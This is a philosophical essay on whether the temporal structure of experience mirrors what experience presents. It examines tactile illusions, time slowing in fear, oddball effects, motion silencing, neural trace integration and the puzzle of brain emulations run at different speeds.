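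With taps 60 milliseconds apart, the sixth tap comes 240 milliseconds after the second. Until then, the full series is identical to the series that stops at the wrist. The brain has no information yet about a tap further up the arm, so it is puzzling that the subject feels the second tap away from the wrist. Subjects misjudge where the taps are but not their order. The illusion still matters for order inheritance because anyone who explains it has to say when the subject feels the displaced tap, and whether that is before the third.

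Rick Grush thinks the subject perceives the second tap twice, first at the wrist when it happens. A few taps later, they have forgotten this and are in a new perceptual state that presents a whole sequence of taps, with the second one slightly up from the wrist. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this kind of explanation Orwellian, after the officials in *1984* who rewrite the historical record. Grush's version breaks order inheritance because the new state presents several taps as successive, but the subject does not have a matching succession of experiences of the displaced taps.

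Phillips says that Orwellian explanations clearly abandon his view, but this seems too quick. Someone could hold that the subject felt the first five taps at the wrist, one after another, and then simply misremembered where they were. In that case the experiences came in the right order and only the memory is wrong, so order inheritance survives. Grush's explanation conflicts with it because he thinks that the later state is itself a perception of the sequence. (The memory version would still be awkward for Phillips's argument from introspection, because subjects would be wrong about an experience they had a fraction of a second earlier.)

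Dainton's explanation in terms of delay fits his version of the extensional model, on which a single experience lasts about half a second. He also rejects the distinction between an act of experiencing and what it presents. Without that distinction, there is only one timing, and the inheritance principle becomes trivial. Phillips keeps the distinction, which he needs if the principle is to be a claim about how two structures are related.

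Dainton suggests that conscious experience runs a hundred milliseconds or so behind the taps. The delay gives the brain time to take later taps into account, so the subject feels the second tap only once, in the wrong place. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this kind of explanation Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, because the brain falsifies the events before the subject experiences them. A delay is compatible with the inheritance principle as long as it is the same for every tap. Even a single tap would probably have to be delayed by the same amount, since the brain can't tell in advance whether more will follow.

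But a hundred milliseconds isn't long enough. At 60 milliseconds between taps, the brain has to wait at least 240 milliseconds for the sixth, and then needs time to process it. Phillips thinks that the full range of similar illusions would require a delay of more than 300 milliseconds. Dennett objects that people can consciously respond to a stimulus almost as fast as their nerves and muscles allow, which leaves little time for such a delay. Phillips doubts that the evidence for this is conclusive, but he would prefer an explanation that doesn't depend on it.

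**Phillips puts longer experiences first.** Phillips thinks both explanations wrongly assume that there must be a fact about what the subject feels just after the second tap, whatever happens next. He thinks the basic facts about experience concern stretches of about half a second, and that what is true at a moment is true only because of the longer stretch it belongs to. For example, suppose a batsman takes half a second to watch a ball travel from one end of the wicket to the other. He experiences the ball's movement at each instant only because that instant is part of the longer experience, not because he has a separate experience of movement at that instant.

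On this view, the moment just after the second tap is part of an experience of five taps at the wrist in the short trial, but part of an experience of taps moving up the arm in the full trial. There is no reason why the second tap should feel the same in both, so Phillips doesn't need to posit a forgotten first experience or a delay. His view is also consistent with order inheritance, because the subject's experience still unfolds in step with the taps as they seem to occur.

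The drawback is that what someone experiences at a moment depends on what happens afterwards. At 200 milliseconds after the second tap, the sixth has not yet happened. Everything in the subject's brain and surroundings up to that point could be the same in both trials, yet in one they are feeling taps that stay at the wrist and in the other taps that have begun to move. *Experience and Time: A Metaphysical Approach* rejects the idea that our most basic experiences are extended in time because it would make them depend on the future in an implausible way.

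Phillips doesn't have to say that the sixth tap changes the past. Whether a runner's first step is the start of a completed marathon also depends on what happens later, and there is nothing mysterious about that. But that concerns how we describe the step in light of later events. It is much harder to believe that how a tap feels to someone now could still be unsettled. Anyone who can't accept that it could be will have to go back to explaining the case by overwriting or delay.

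Phillips's explanation also seems to need the later taps to fall within the same basic experience. That works with taps 60 milliseconds apart. But if they are nearly 200 milliseconds apart, the sixth comes almost 800 milliseconds after the second, and Dainton's half-second basic experiences are too short to include both. Dennett and Kinsbourne mention series of taps lasting two or three seconds. If subjects still feel the second tap in the wrong place at that pace, Phillips will need longer basic experiences than Dainton's.

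### Why fast responses do not settle it

Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that asking subjects to respond quickly cannot decide between overwriting and delay. They discuss a test with two coloured lights that flash 200 milliseconds apart, but the same reasoning applies to taps. Suppose subjects are told to press a button as soon as they feel a tap at the wrist, and they press it too early for the sixth tap to have had any influence. It looks as though they felt the tap at the wrist and then forgot it. But a supporter of delay can say that they pressed the button *before* becoming conscious of the tap, because the instruction could have set up a response that didn't need to wait for consciousness. Both explanations then predict the same button presses and the same reports, and Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between them is only verbal.

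The same problem would arise with visual masking. One shape flashes on a screen, another follows it a moment later, and people report seeing only the second. Dennett and Kinsbourne note that people still do much better than chance when guessing whether there were two. If an experiment found that they did even better when they had to answer quickly, that would suggest that the brain has information about the first shape early on and then loses it. But it wouldn't show that the information was ever conscious, because a fast response might rely on unconscious processing that the second shape later disrupts.

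Phillips could also accept such a result, since on his view the information someone can use at a moment doesn't determine what they are experiencing at that moment. Even if people did see the first shape and then forget it, that alone would not refute order inheritance. A critic would also have to show that a new perception replaces the lost experience and presents a succession all at once, as Grush believes, and that the replacement is not just a false memory. A faster button press can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

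## Perceived duration and rate as tests of the principle (2007 onwards)

The dispute over order is about intervals of a few hundred milliseconds, within which it is hard to tell when someone experienced what. Duration looks easier to test, because people sometimes report that an event seemed to last many times longer than it did. Drivers in car crashes, falling climbers and pilots who eject often say that time slowed down. Suppose a crash takes two seconds and the driver's experience presents it as lasting twenty. Absolute inheritance then requires the driver to have a twenty-second experience. But the driver might pass out on impact, and so be unable to experience anything for the other eighteen seconds.

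Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, raises this problem for his own view with the example of a climber who falls for one second but feels as if the fall took ten. He grants that a ten-second experience of the fall is conceivable, but doesn't find it credible as a general account of such cases. The problem remains even if we don't experience time in seconds. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that we can see how wide a table is without seeing its width in inches or centimetres, and we might perceive duration in the same way. But if the climber's experience presents the fall as having a particular duration, and that duration is in fact ten seconds, absolute inheritance still requires a ten-second experience.

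### Slowed time and racing thoughts

Phillips responds that experience presents durations only in relation to each other. This alone doesn't explain why everything around the climber seems slow, since the events in the scene keep the same proportions to each other. The climber might be comparing the fall with what happened just before it, but then relative inheritance would require the experience of the fall to last much longer than the experiences before it, which is hardly more believable.

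So Phillips looks for the comparison in the climber's own mind. While we are awake, we are nearly always thinking, remembering or imagining something, and these activities take time too. He suggests that we perceive how long events last partly by comparing them with this mental activity. In a crisis our thoughts race, so we think far more than usual during the same event.

For example, suppose the climber normally has two thoughts a second but has twenty during a one-second fall. The fall then seems twenty times as long as a thought, whereas a one-second event would usually seem only twice as long. The experience of the fall also lasts twenty times as long as each of those thoughts, so relative inheritance holds, and the whole experience fits into one second.

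On this account the climber's experience is accurate, and only the judgement that the fall took ten seconds is wrong. Phillips still allows for real illusions of duration. A lightning strike lasts around fifty microseconds, but it arguably looks about as long as a heartbeat sounds. In that case experience misrepresents the ratio of their durations, and relative inheritance implies that the two experiences are about equally long.

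Phillips appeals to memory to explain how we judge durations in seconds. We have learned roughly how much thinking fits into a second and how much happens around us in that time. Normally both standards give the same answer. In a crisis, someone who judges by their thoughts will conclude that the world slowed down, while someone who judges by events around them will conclude that their mind sped up. Survivors often report both. When Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed people who had believed they were about to die, 78% described an altered passage of time, almost always a slowing, and 68% described faster thoughts.

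Phillips thinks these double reports are a problem for anyone who believes that experience presents duration absolutely, because if the world simply looked slow, survivors would have no reason to add that their thoughts were fast. But a survivor who knows that the crash took two seconds, and remembers thinking a great deal, can work out afterwards that the thoughts must have been fast. The percentages also imply that at least one in ten of those interviewed reported altered time without reporting faster thoughts, though they may have had fast thoughts and not mentioned them.

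Lee's more basic objection is that conscious thought doesn't by itself give anyone an experience of duration, so Phillips's proposal works only if the brain has a mechanism that tracks time by the amount of thinking. Most psychologists already believe in a timing mechanism, but of a different kind. In the standard model, an internal pacemaker gives off pulses, an accumulator counts them, and the brain compares the total with totals stored in memory. If the pacemaker speeds up, more pulses accumulate and the interval seems longer.

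This model explains effects besides fear. In the 1930s Hudson Hoagland found that when his wife had a fever, events seemed to her to take longer than usual. Stimulants such as cocaine and caffeine lead people to overestimate intervals, while antipsychotics such as haloperidol have the opposite effect. A train of clicks before or during a stimulus makes the stimulus seem longer. Phillips suggests that all of these might work by speeding up or slowing down thought. He cites an experiment in which people did arithmetic faster when they heard repeated clicks, but not when they heard white noise, which doesn't affect how long things seem to last either. He admits that test scores are only a rough guide to the speed of thought, because someone who is panicking may think fast and do badly.

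He also argues that his account makes better evolutionary sense. If a tiger is running towards you, it helps to think faster, but it doesn't help if the tiger only *seems* slow, because you have no more time to escape. This is a good point against anyone who thinks the illusion itself is useful. But a supporter of the internal clock could say that fear speeds up both the clock and the preparation for action, and that only the preparation is useful.

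### The free-fall experiment

In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether frightened people see the world as if in slow motion. A slow-motion film of a hummingbird shows wingbeats that are normally too fast to see. If fear slowed experience in the same way, frightened people should see changes that are normally too fast for them.

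The researchers built a wrist-worn display that alternated a number with its negative image. At slow rates the number is easy to read, but above a certain rate the two images blend and it disappears. They found the rate at which each participant could no longer read the numbers, then shortened each image by a further 6 milliseconds. The participants tried to read the display while falling backwards from a tower into a net 31 metres below, a fall that took 2.49 seconds.

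Seven participants also estimated how long a fall took. After watching someone else fall, they imagined the drop and timed it with a stopwatch. After their own fall, they timed it again from memory. The average estimate rose 36%, from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds. If their vision had become 36% faster, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. They did far worse than that, and no better than a control group that stayed on the ground.

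Stetson and colleagues concluded that time slows down in memory and not in perception. Frightening events may leave richer memories, which people then take as a sign that more time passed. This would help defenders of absolute inheritance, because the principle applies only to what an experience presents at the time. If the fall never seemed long while it was happening, the experience did not present a long duration that it would have to match.

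But the experiment shows only that fear didn't sharpen the participants' vision by as much as it lengthened their estimates. To conclude that the fall didn't feel long at the time, one has to assume that a longer felt duration would bring sharper vision, which both Phillips and Lee question. Lee points out that hearing picks up much finer differences in time than vision does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Similarly, taking off your glasses makes your vision less sharp without making time seem to speed up. On Phillips's account, racing thoughts would make the fall seem long without making the numbers easier to read.

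The effect was also small compared with what survivors describe, and nobody came close to experiencing a two-second event as lasting twenty seconds. The participants overestimated the duration of their own falls by about 19%, and part of the 36% difference arose because they had underestimated the earlier falls. They also knew they would land safely in a net.

More recent work makes it harder to treat slowed time as a single effect. *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat* (2024) notes that almost everyone who describes a car crash or natural disaster mentions time slowing down. Laboratory results vary much more. A review from January 2026, *State-Dependent Distortions of Short-Range Internal Timing*, describes experiments in which people under stress overestimated intervals, underestimated them or estimated them as usual. It also reports that many people in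 states of high arousal say afterwards that time sped up.

The kind of emotion may matter as well. According to *The mind's clock in sport*, a review from July 2026, novice skydivers who felt more fear judged their jump longer, while those who felt more excitement judged it shorter. In an older experiment, people moving towards a precipice thought five seconds had passed after 3.37 seconds, while people moving away from it thought so after 4.22 seconds. But *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020) found that anxiety led people to underestimate intervals, while fear had no significant effect.

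Hoerl also notes that how fast time seems to pass often doesn't match people's estimates of how long an interval lasted. Someone may sincerely say that time crawled and still give a normal estimate. A critic of absolute inheritance therefore can't simply take "time slowed down" to mean that the event seemed to last a certain number of seconds.

### Oddballs, and sounds compared with lights

The oddball effect is smaller but much easier to reproduce. When people see the same picture several times and then a different one, the different one seems to last longer. In a 2004 experiment that Phillips discusses, people saw a series of black circles, each lasting 1,050 milliseconds, with one red circle among them. The red circle seemed to last as long as the black ones when it lasted only 800 milliseconds, about a quarter less.

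In his 2009 doctoral thesis, which Phillips quotes, Lee used this effect against the inheritance principle. If the red circle seems to last 1,050 milliseconds, absolute inheritance requires an experience of that length. But the circle was there for only 800 milliseconds, so the experience must run on for another 250, and later experiences will have to start late. After four oddballs they would be a full second behind, and Lee thinks that with enough oddballs the delay could reach any length. (The blank gaps between pictures could absorb some of it, but then the experiences of the gaps would have to shrink.)

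Phillips replies that the effect is only relative. The red circle seems as long as the black ones, but this could be because the black circles seem shorter than they are. Relative inheritance then requires only that the experiences of the black circles are short too, and no delay builds up. He also suggests that the experience of the oddball might expand a little while the experiences of the repeated pictures contract.

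Some experimental evidence supports him. Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007), in *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, found that an unexpected photograph seemed about 12% longer than the repeated ones. The first picture in a series also seemed longer than the ones that followed when these were repeats, but not when every picture was different. Similarly, the first number seemed longer when participants saw the numbers 1 to 5 in order, but not when the numbers were scrambled. Frightening oddballs, such as sharks and pointed guns, had no more effect than neutral ones. Neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus (repetition suppression), and Pariyadath and Eagleman suggest that this shortens the apparent duration of anything predictable.

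Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The perceived duration of expected events* (2022) describes it as unclear and cites experiments that cast doubt on a general role for predictability. Attention is another possible cause. Karsilar, van Rijn and Mathôt (2026) point out in *Attention modulates the effects of stimulus brightness and contrast on time perception* that many experiments have found that people perceive things they attend to as lasting longer. If attention makes the oddball seem longer and nothing else seems shorter, Lee's delay is a problem again.

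Phillips also replies that the oddball effect may not be an illusion. A round coin looks elliptical from an angle, and you might well match it to an ellipse on a page, but you don't misperceive the coin, because you can still see that it is round. Perhaps attention similarly changes how long the red circle looks without hiding its real length. This reply seems less convincing, because people in these experiments show no sign of also perceiving that the red circle was shorter, as you can see that the coin is round.

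People also tend to judge a sound to be longer than a light of the same duration. The defender of relative inheritance can again say that the experience of the sound is too long, that the experience of the light is too short, or both. Neither is a repeat, so repetition suppression can't explain the difference. But the comparison alone doesn't show how long either experience lasted, so it can't refute the principle.

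Pariyadath and Eagleman ran another test that is harder for the principle to accommodate. They asked whether an oddball that seems longer also seems to happen in slow motion. In one version each picture came with a beep, and participants compared the pitch of the beep that came with the oddball to the pitch of the others. In another version the pictures themselves flickered, the ordinary ones at ten flashes a second, and participants compared the rates. Neither pitch nor flicker seemed slower during the oddball. (Lee, who cites this result, describes the oddball as a sound and the flicker as a separate visual stimulus, but the oddball was a picture and it was the picture that flickered.)

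The pitch result has little bearing on inheritance. A 391-hertz beep vibrates 391 times a second, but nobody hears that many separate parts, so the experience doesn't present a rate that it could inherit. People do see the flashes in a flickering picture come and go. At ten flashes a second, a half-second picture contains five flashes. Suppose the oddball seems 12% longer than the other pictures, with the same number of flashes at the same rate. No experience could have all three properties, because the same number of flashes at the same rate must take the same time.

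Phillips could say that nobody counts flashes at that speed, so the experience presents a rate and a duration but no number. If the experience of a repeated picture is shorter than the picture, the experience may leave out part of the first flash. The test was also fairly coarse. The oddball flickered at one of seven rates between 6.25 and 25 flashes a second, which isn't ideal for detecting a change of about a tenth, and Pariyadath and Eagleman measured the 12% effect in separate trials. But the result suggests that the brain can change how long something seems without changing how fast it seems to go. If experience regularly presents combinations of length, number and rate that no event could have, the inheritance principle can't be true of all three at once.

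Lee takes the flicker result as evidence that the brain has no single clock whose speed affects everything we experience. Newer findings complicate this a little. *Distortions of space and time in and around objects and events*, a review from February 2026, reports that an oddball anywhere in a display seems to lengthen time for everything else in it, and that the effect also occurs with silences in place of sounds. So the distortion of duration can spread to other things in the display, even if it doesn't change how fast they seem to flicker.

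### Two events in no particular order

When two clicks of different pitch come close enough together, a listener may hear both but be unable to tell which came first. Psychologists call the smallest gap at which people notice two events the fusion threshold. The order threshold is the larger gap people need to tell which event came first. Hoerl traces the modern work on both thresholds to an experiment Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick reported in 1961.

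Between the two thresholds, experience presents the clicks as non-simultaneous but doesn't present either as first. If the experiences of the clicks are also non-simultaneous, one must come first, so they have an order that the listener's experience doesn't present. The inheritance principle allows this, because it doesn't require experience to present all of its own temporal structure. A critic would need a stronger principle, on which experience has *only* the temporal properties it presents.

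The case does more damage to Phillips's introspective argument for the principle. He argued that people can know the temporal structure of their experience simply by having it, but here the listener's experiences have an order that the listener can't discover. Phillips could reply that the basic facts about experience concern stretches of about half a second, and that there may be no separate experiences of clicks a few milliseconds apart. But then he can't say that the experiences inherit the clicks' non-simultaneity.

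### Motion silencing

In 2011 the vision scientists Jordan Suchow and George Alvarez described an illusion they called silencing. The viewer looks at a point surrounded by a ring of 100 dots that keep changing colour. The changes are obvious while the ring is still. When it rotates, the dots appear to stop changing, although they are changing as fast as before.

The viewer might be seeing out-of-date colours, in which case the dots would seem to freeze when the ring started to move and suddenly flip to their real colours when it stopped. Alternatively, the viewer might see each dot's current colour throughout but fail to notice that it has changed. Suchow and Alvarez found that viewers can correctly judge the current state of the dots during silencing, which supports the second explanation.

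The philosopher Sebastian Watzl used this against the inheritance principle. If viewers see the current colours, someone watching a dot turn from red to green experiences red and then green, so their experience changes, yet the dot doesn't seem to change. Watzl concluded that the changes we experience are not closely related to the changes in our experience.

Phillips disputes that silencing is a counterexample, because failing to present a change isn't the same as presenting something as unchanging. The viewer's experience can change without presenting any change, as it does when someone watches the hour hand of a clock.

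Phillips's reply works if viewers merely fail to see the dots change. But if each dot actually looks as though it is staying the same colour, experience presents constancy over time, and an experience that goes from red to green isn't constant in that respect. Viewers do say that the dots appear to stop changing, but people would also say that the hour hand looks still, so this description doesn't settle whether they see constancy or only fail to see change.

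Alternatively, viewers may not experience the colours of individual dots clearly enough for Watzl's argument to apply. Marco Turi and David Burr attributed silencing to a combination of crowding and the motion of the whole ring. Crowding is the difficulty of identifying something in the corner of your eye when other things surround it. *Attention moderates the motion silencing effect for dynamic orientation changes* (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw three rings of dots, one inside another, and judged in which of two intervals the dots in the middle ring had changed size. They missed the change more often when the dots were closer together.

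If crowding blends neighbouring dots, the viewer may see a ring of mixed colours without distinctly experiencing any one dot as red and then as green. The mixture stays roughly the same while the individual dots change, so the viewer's experience might stay roughly the same too. Other researchers have since found that silencing doesn't require the dots to move together, so Turi and Burr's explanation may be incomplete. But as long as crowding contributes to silencing, Watzl can't assume that the viewer's experience tracks every dot.

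### From neural code to experience

All these cases start from how things seem, but Lee's main argument for atomism, which he calls the trace integration argument, starts from how the brain handles information about time. When light from a moving object reaches the eye, the order of the signals at first reflects the order of events. To use this order, the brain has to compare earlier signals with later ones, and it converts the result into a form that is available all at once.

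Suppose you see lightning and hear thunder a moment later. When the thunder reaches your brain, the activity that the lightning caused is already over. If it had left no trace, you would be in the same state as someone who had heard thunder alone, and you couldn't report that the lightning came first. So the brain must keep a trace of the lightning and combine it with the signal from the thunder. *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* quotes Lee's full argument, which goes roughly like this:

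1. Speech, reasoning and deliberate action can use information about timing only after the brain has integrated the traces.
2. Unless we have strong evidence to the contrary, we should assume that what we experience is available for these purposes.
3. So we should assume that the integrated representation is what realises our experience of timing.
4. This representation represents all the events at once, or over the same short interval.
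5. Experiences have the same timing if the brain processes that realise them have the same timing.
6. So the experience of the lightning and the experience of the thunder have the same timing, even though the lightning seems to come first.

If this is right, order inheritance and relative inheritance are both false. The argument doesn't depend on any illusion, so it would apply to nearly everything we perceive.

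Step 1 is hard to deny, since the past can affect what you say now only through something it left behind. The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. A stopwatch can show the whole duration of a race at once, although the race was spread over that time. Your experience might likewise be spread over the lightning and the thunder and leave behind an integrated record that you use when you speak. What you experienced would then be available to you, as step 2 requires, but the record would not be the experience.

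Lee can reply that the brain's earlier activity isn't a good candidate for an experience of succession, because it includes a response to lightning and then a response to thunder, but nothing that represents the thunder as coming after the lightning. He makes a similar point about duration. If the brain measures an interval by accumulating something, he thinks the accumulator's output is more likely to realise the experience of duration than the process it has been measuring, because that process could go on in a creature with no sense of time.

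This is a serious reason to favour step 3, but it assumes that an experience of succession must be realised by something that explicitly represents succession. Extensionalists deny this because they think that hearing the thunder as part of the same experience as seeing the lightning is already an experience of succession. So the neuroscience shows how people can report the order of events, but drawing a conclusion about the timing of experience from it still requires a philosophical assumption.

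Phillips could also reject step 5, since he makes no claim about the timing of neural events. But then he would need another account of when experiences occur, and it would be odd if they happened at quite different times from the brain activity that realises them.

### Different rules for different experiences

Viera accepts that the brain integrates traces but denies that this rules out mirroring. When a tone lasts 80 milliseconds, some state of the brain at the end must make the full duration available. But earlier stages of the process leading to that state may have represented the tone as lasting 50, 60 and 70 milliseconds. If those stages belong to the experience and come in the right order at the right intervals, the experience mirrors the tone.

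Whether this happens depends on the mechanism, and Viera argues that the brain has several. The drug midazolam makes people worse at telling apart durations of about a second but not durations of about 50 milliseconds, while haloperidol affects both. Psilocybin impairs timing only above about two seconds. Rapid eye movements shorten the apparent duration of what people see but not of what they hear. Viera therefore thinks we should ask separately of each kind of temporal experience whether it mirrors what it presents, and gives one example that does and one that doesn't.

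Viera's example of mirroring uses a model in which the brain tells time without a dedicated clock. A short tone sets off activity in a network of neurons that keeps changing after the tone begins. The state of the network therefore carries information about how much time has passed, much as the ripples in a pond carry information about how long ago a pebble fell in.

The model predicts that an earlier sound should interfere with timing, because the brain is still responding to it when the next sound arrives. Uma Karmarkar and Dean Buonomano found this interference in 2007. People judged the duration of very short tones less accurately when the gap after a preceding tone varied from trial to trial. The effect disappeared with tones longer than about 300 milliseconds, which suggests that the brain times longer intervals differently.

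In this model, the network reaches the state representing 80 milliseconds about 10 milliseconds after the state representing 70 milliseconds. Viera concludes that the experience mirrors the tone. An atomist will object that the final state alone realises the experience and the earlier ones merely cause it. Viera replies that atomists can't consider only the present instant, since they accept that experiences take time.

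But an atomist doesn't have to choose an instant. Lee could say that the experience lasts for only the final 10 milliseconds, for example, and that the build-up comes before it. The model describes how the network's activity changes but doesn't specify which part of that activity is the experience, so Viera needs a further reason to include the earlier stages.

**Order across the senses.** In Viera's example without mirroring, signals from your foot take longer to reach your brain than signals from your eyes, yet the sight and feel of kicking a ball seem simultaneous. The brain compensates for such differences and can learn to compensate for new ones. If an experimenter adds a short delay between a button press and a flash, people get used to it. When the experimenter then removes the delay, the flash can seem to come before the press that caused it.

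Ming Bo Cai and colleagues proposed in 2012 that some neurons respond to particular delays between two signals. In their model, these neurons feed into two opposed groups, one signalling that the press came first and the other that the flash did. The balance between the groups determines the apparent order. Adaptation shifts this balance, so signals with the same timing can produce a different apparent order. The flash can therefore seem to come first even if nothing about it is processed before the press.

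An extensionalist could say that all this takes place before the experience, which then unfolds in the apparent order. Viera replies that the model already explains people's judgements, so there is no need for another stage. That is a reason to prefer the simpler account, but it doesn't refute the extensionalist, because the model explains how people come to judge that the flash was first and leaves open when they see the flash and feel the press.

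Viera's examples are therefore less decisive than he suggests, though his general point seems right. If the brain times a 50-millisecond tone, a three-second pause and the order of a touch and a flash in different ways, we have little reason to expect one rule to cover them all. The results bear on different versions of the principle:

| Result | Version at risk | What the critic still has to show |
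|---|---|---|
| Time seems to slow in a crisis | Absolute inheritance | The experience presented a long duration at the time, and not only in relation to thoughts |
| Oddballs, and sounds compared with lights | Relative inheritance; absolute inheritance if experience presents seconds | The lengths of the experiences don't match the apparent ratio |
| An oddball seems longer but its flicker doesn't seem slower | Relative inheritance, together with inheritance of rate and number | A single experience presents length, rate and number together |
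| Two clicks seem non-simultaneous but in no order | None of the three versions | Experience has only the temporal properties it presents |
| Motion silencing | Inheritance of constancy, which none of the three versions covers | The dots look unchanging while the viewer's experience of them changes |
| Trace integration | Order and relative inheritance; absolute inheritance except by coincidence | The integrated representation realises the experience |
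| A flash seems to come before the press that caused it | Order inheritance | The experience of the flash doesn't come before the experience of the press |

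## What the principle predicts for emulations run at other speeds (2011 onwards)

Fear and surprise may change how long an event seems to last, but the brain keeps running at about its usual speed. A simulated brain could run at any speed its hardware allowed. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload (their word for an emulation) running a thousand times faster than the brain it copies. Someone connects it to a video camera and drops a coffee mug. While the mug falls, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. One second on the clock corresponds to about 17 minutes of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call subjective time.

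Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from a subject's estimate of it. You may believe it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, or take a stimulant that makes your thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed. They don't think your subjective time has sped up in either case. They suggest that even on cocaine, the brain's basic computations probably run at about normal speed, and the drug only makes the brain jump from thought to thought more often. By this standard, Phillips's falling climber, who has twenty thoughts in a one-second fall, lives through only about a second. The upload lives through a thousand seconds for every second on the clock, whatever it believes about the time.

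This comes close to the step-indexed view, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't offer a theory of what subjective time is. They also propose, without arguing for it, the moral principle that where the duration of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They ask whether an upload sentenced to four years in prison should serve them in clock time or subjective time. At *k* = 1,000, four subjective years would take about 35 hours of clock time, and four clock years would amount to 4,000 subjective years.

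This leaves open how long the upload's experiences last. The upload spends several subjective minutes reading the newspaper, and the reading may seem to take that long, but less than a second passes on the clock. Anyone who accepts the inheritance principle has to say whether the experience lasts several minutes or less than a second.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

A sound inside a simulation is an easier first case than a real mug. Suppose an emulation lives in a simulated room where a loudspeaker plays a two-second tone. At *k* = 1 the machine takes two seconds to compute this. At *k* = 1,000 it takes 2 milliseconds, and at *k* = 1/1,000 it takes 2,000 seconds, or just over 33 minutes. The room speeds up and slows down with the emulation, so the machine goes through the same states in the same order at every speed. A clock on the simulated wall always advances two seconds during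 the tone, and the emulation gives the same description of what it heard afterwards.

(According to the theory of relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about how long a process took. But as Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), points out, they will all agree on what a clock travelling with the hardware recorded.)

Nobody has run such an emulation. The results below follow from the definitions and some arithmetic, and nobody has observed them. Consider four claims:

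1. At *k* = 1, the emulation's experience presents the tone as lasting two seconds.
2. Absolute inheritance is true, so an experience that presents something as lasting two seconds lasts two seconds.
3. What an experience presents depends on the computation, and not on how fast the machine runs it.
4. An experience occupies the same stretch of clock time as the physical process that realises it.

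Each of these claims is plausible, but they can't all be true. Claims 1 and 2 imply that the experience lasts two seconds at *k* = 1, so by claim 4 the process that realises it also takes two seconds. At *k* = 1,000 the same process takes 2 milliseconds, so by claim 4 the experience lasts 2 milliseconds. But by claim 3 the experience still presents a two-second tone, so by claim 2 it must last two seconds. The slow run leads to the same contradiction, because the experience would have to last both two seconds and 33 minutes.

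At *k* = 1 the four claims are consistent, so anyone who thinks only about ordinary brains can accept them all. They become inconsistent when the speed changes. If the process behind an experience takes *r* seconds at *k* = 1, it takes *r*/*k* seconds at speed *k*. If the presented duration is always *p*, the two durations are equal only at *k* = *r*/*p*.

Suppose atomists are right and a single atom presents the whole two-second tone, while the process that realises the atom takes 50 milliseconds at ordinary speed (*k* = 1). Absolute inheritance is then false for this experience at that speed, but it becomes true if someone slows the machine down by a factor of 40. It would be strange if slowing the hardware gave the emulation a better kind of access to the tone. If claims 3 and 4 are true, absolute inheritance can hold at only one speed, and even there the match in duration may be a coincidence.

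### Could the experience outlast the computation?

Claim 4 is Lee's Temporal Identity Principle. Builes and Impagnatiello, in *Experience and Time: A Metaphysical Approach*, explain why it appeals to physicalists. If an experience is a physical process, it must last as long as that process. Other physicalists hold only that experiences exist in virtue of physical processes. They could reject the principle without contradicting themselves, but Builes and Impagnatiello think it is the natural view for them too. A party, for example, exists in virtue of what the guests are doing and lasts exactly as long as they are doing it.

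They acknowledge a possible exception. What a word means today may depend on how people have used it over many years, so the facts that give it its meaning are spread over more time than the meaning itself. But this would help only with the slow emulation, where a 33-minute process has to produce a two-second experience. In the fast emulation, a 2-millisecond process has to produce an experience a thousand times as long.

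It is also hard to tell which physical process realises an experience. Connolly, Arsenault and colleagues raise this problem in their report on a 2013 workshop in Toronto, where Lee argued that physicalists should accept the principle. They ask how we can know that we have found the process that realises an experience, and not one of its causes or effects. This is a real obstacle to measuring how long anyone's experience lasts, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. Whichever part of the computation realises the experience, the machine gets through it a thousand times faster at *k* = 1,000. (If the process were instantaneous, it would be instantaneous at every speed. But then by claim 4 the experience would never have lasted two seconds in the first place.)

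Dualists have the best chance of rejecting claim 4. They think that experiences are not physical and that laws of nature connect them to physical processes. Builes and Impagnatiello note that a dualist can say that an experience happens at the end of the physical process, or even after it. But to reject claim 4, the laws would also have to stretch the experience in the fast run and compress it in the slow one, so that it always lasted two seconds.

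Suppose they do. A machine running at *k* = 1,000 computes an hour of the emulation's life in 3.6 seconds, but the emulation's experience of that hour still lasts an hour. Nearly all of the experience happens after the machine has finished, and it presumably continues even if someone has destroyed the machine. The emulation will also comment on its experiences too early. If it announces half a simulated second after the tone that the sound has stopped, it does so 2.5 milliseconds into the run, when it still has nearly two seconds of the tone to hear. In the slow run, the experience takes up only two seconds of the 33 minutes, and nothing about the computation determines which two.

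Builes and Impagnatiello also discuss a weaker rule, the Temporal Inclusion Principle, on which an experience must cover the whole time its physical correlate takes but can last longer. Replacing claim 4 with this rule avoids the contradiction at *k* = 1,000, because a two-second experience can include a 2-millisecond process, but not at *k* = 1/1,000, because two seconds can't include 33 minutes. So even a dualist who wants to keep absolute inheritance has to reject both principles and accept experiences that continue when nothing is producing them.

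### Could speed change what the emulation hears?

If claim 3 is false, absolute inheritance can survive in a different way. The fast emulation's experience lasts 2 milliseconds because it hears the tone as lasting 2 milliseconds, and the slow emulation hears it as lasting 33 minutes. Other temporal properties would have to change too. If a simulated lamp blinks twice in every simulated second, the fast emulation would see it blink 2,000 times a second. The fast emulation's experiences would be consistent with each other, since it would experience everything in the room as shorter and faster by the same factor.

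But the emulation can't tell the difference. The machine computes the same description at every speed, so at *k* = 1,000 the emulation would hear the tone for 33 minutes and still describe it as lasting about two seconds. Its memories and its comparison with the clock on the simulated wall would also be the same. If someone raised *k* from 1 to 1,000 in the middle of a conversation between two emulations, what they heard would change enormously, but they would say the same words and have no way of noticing the change.

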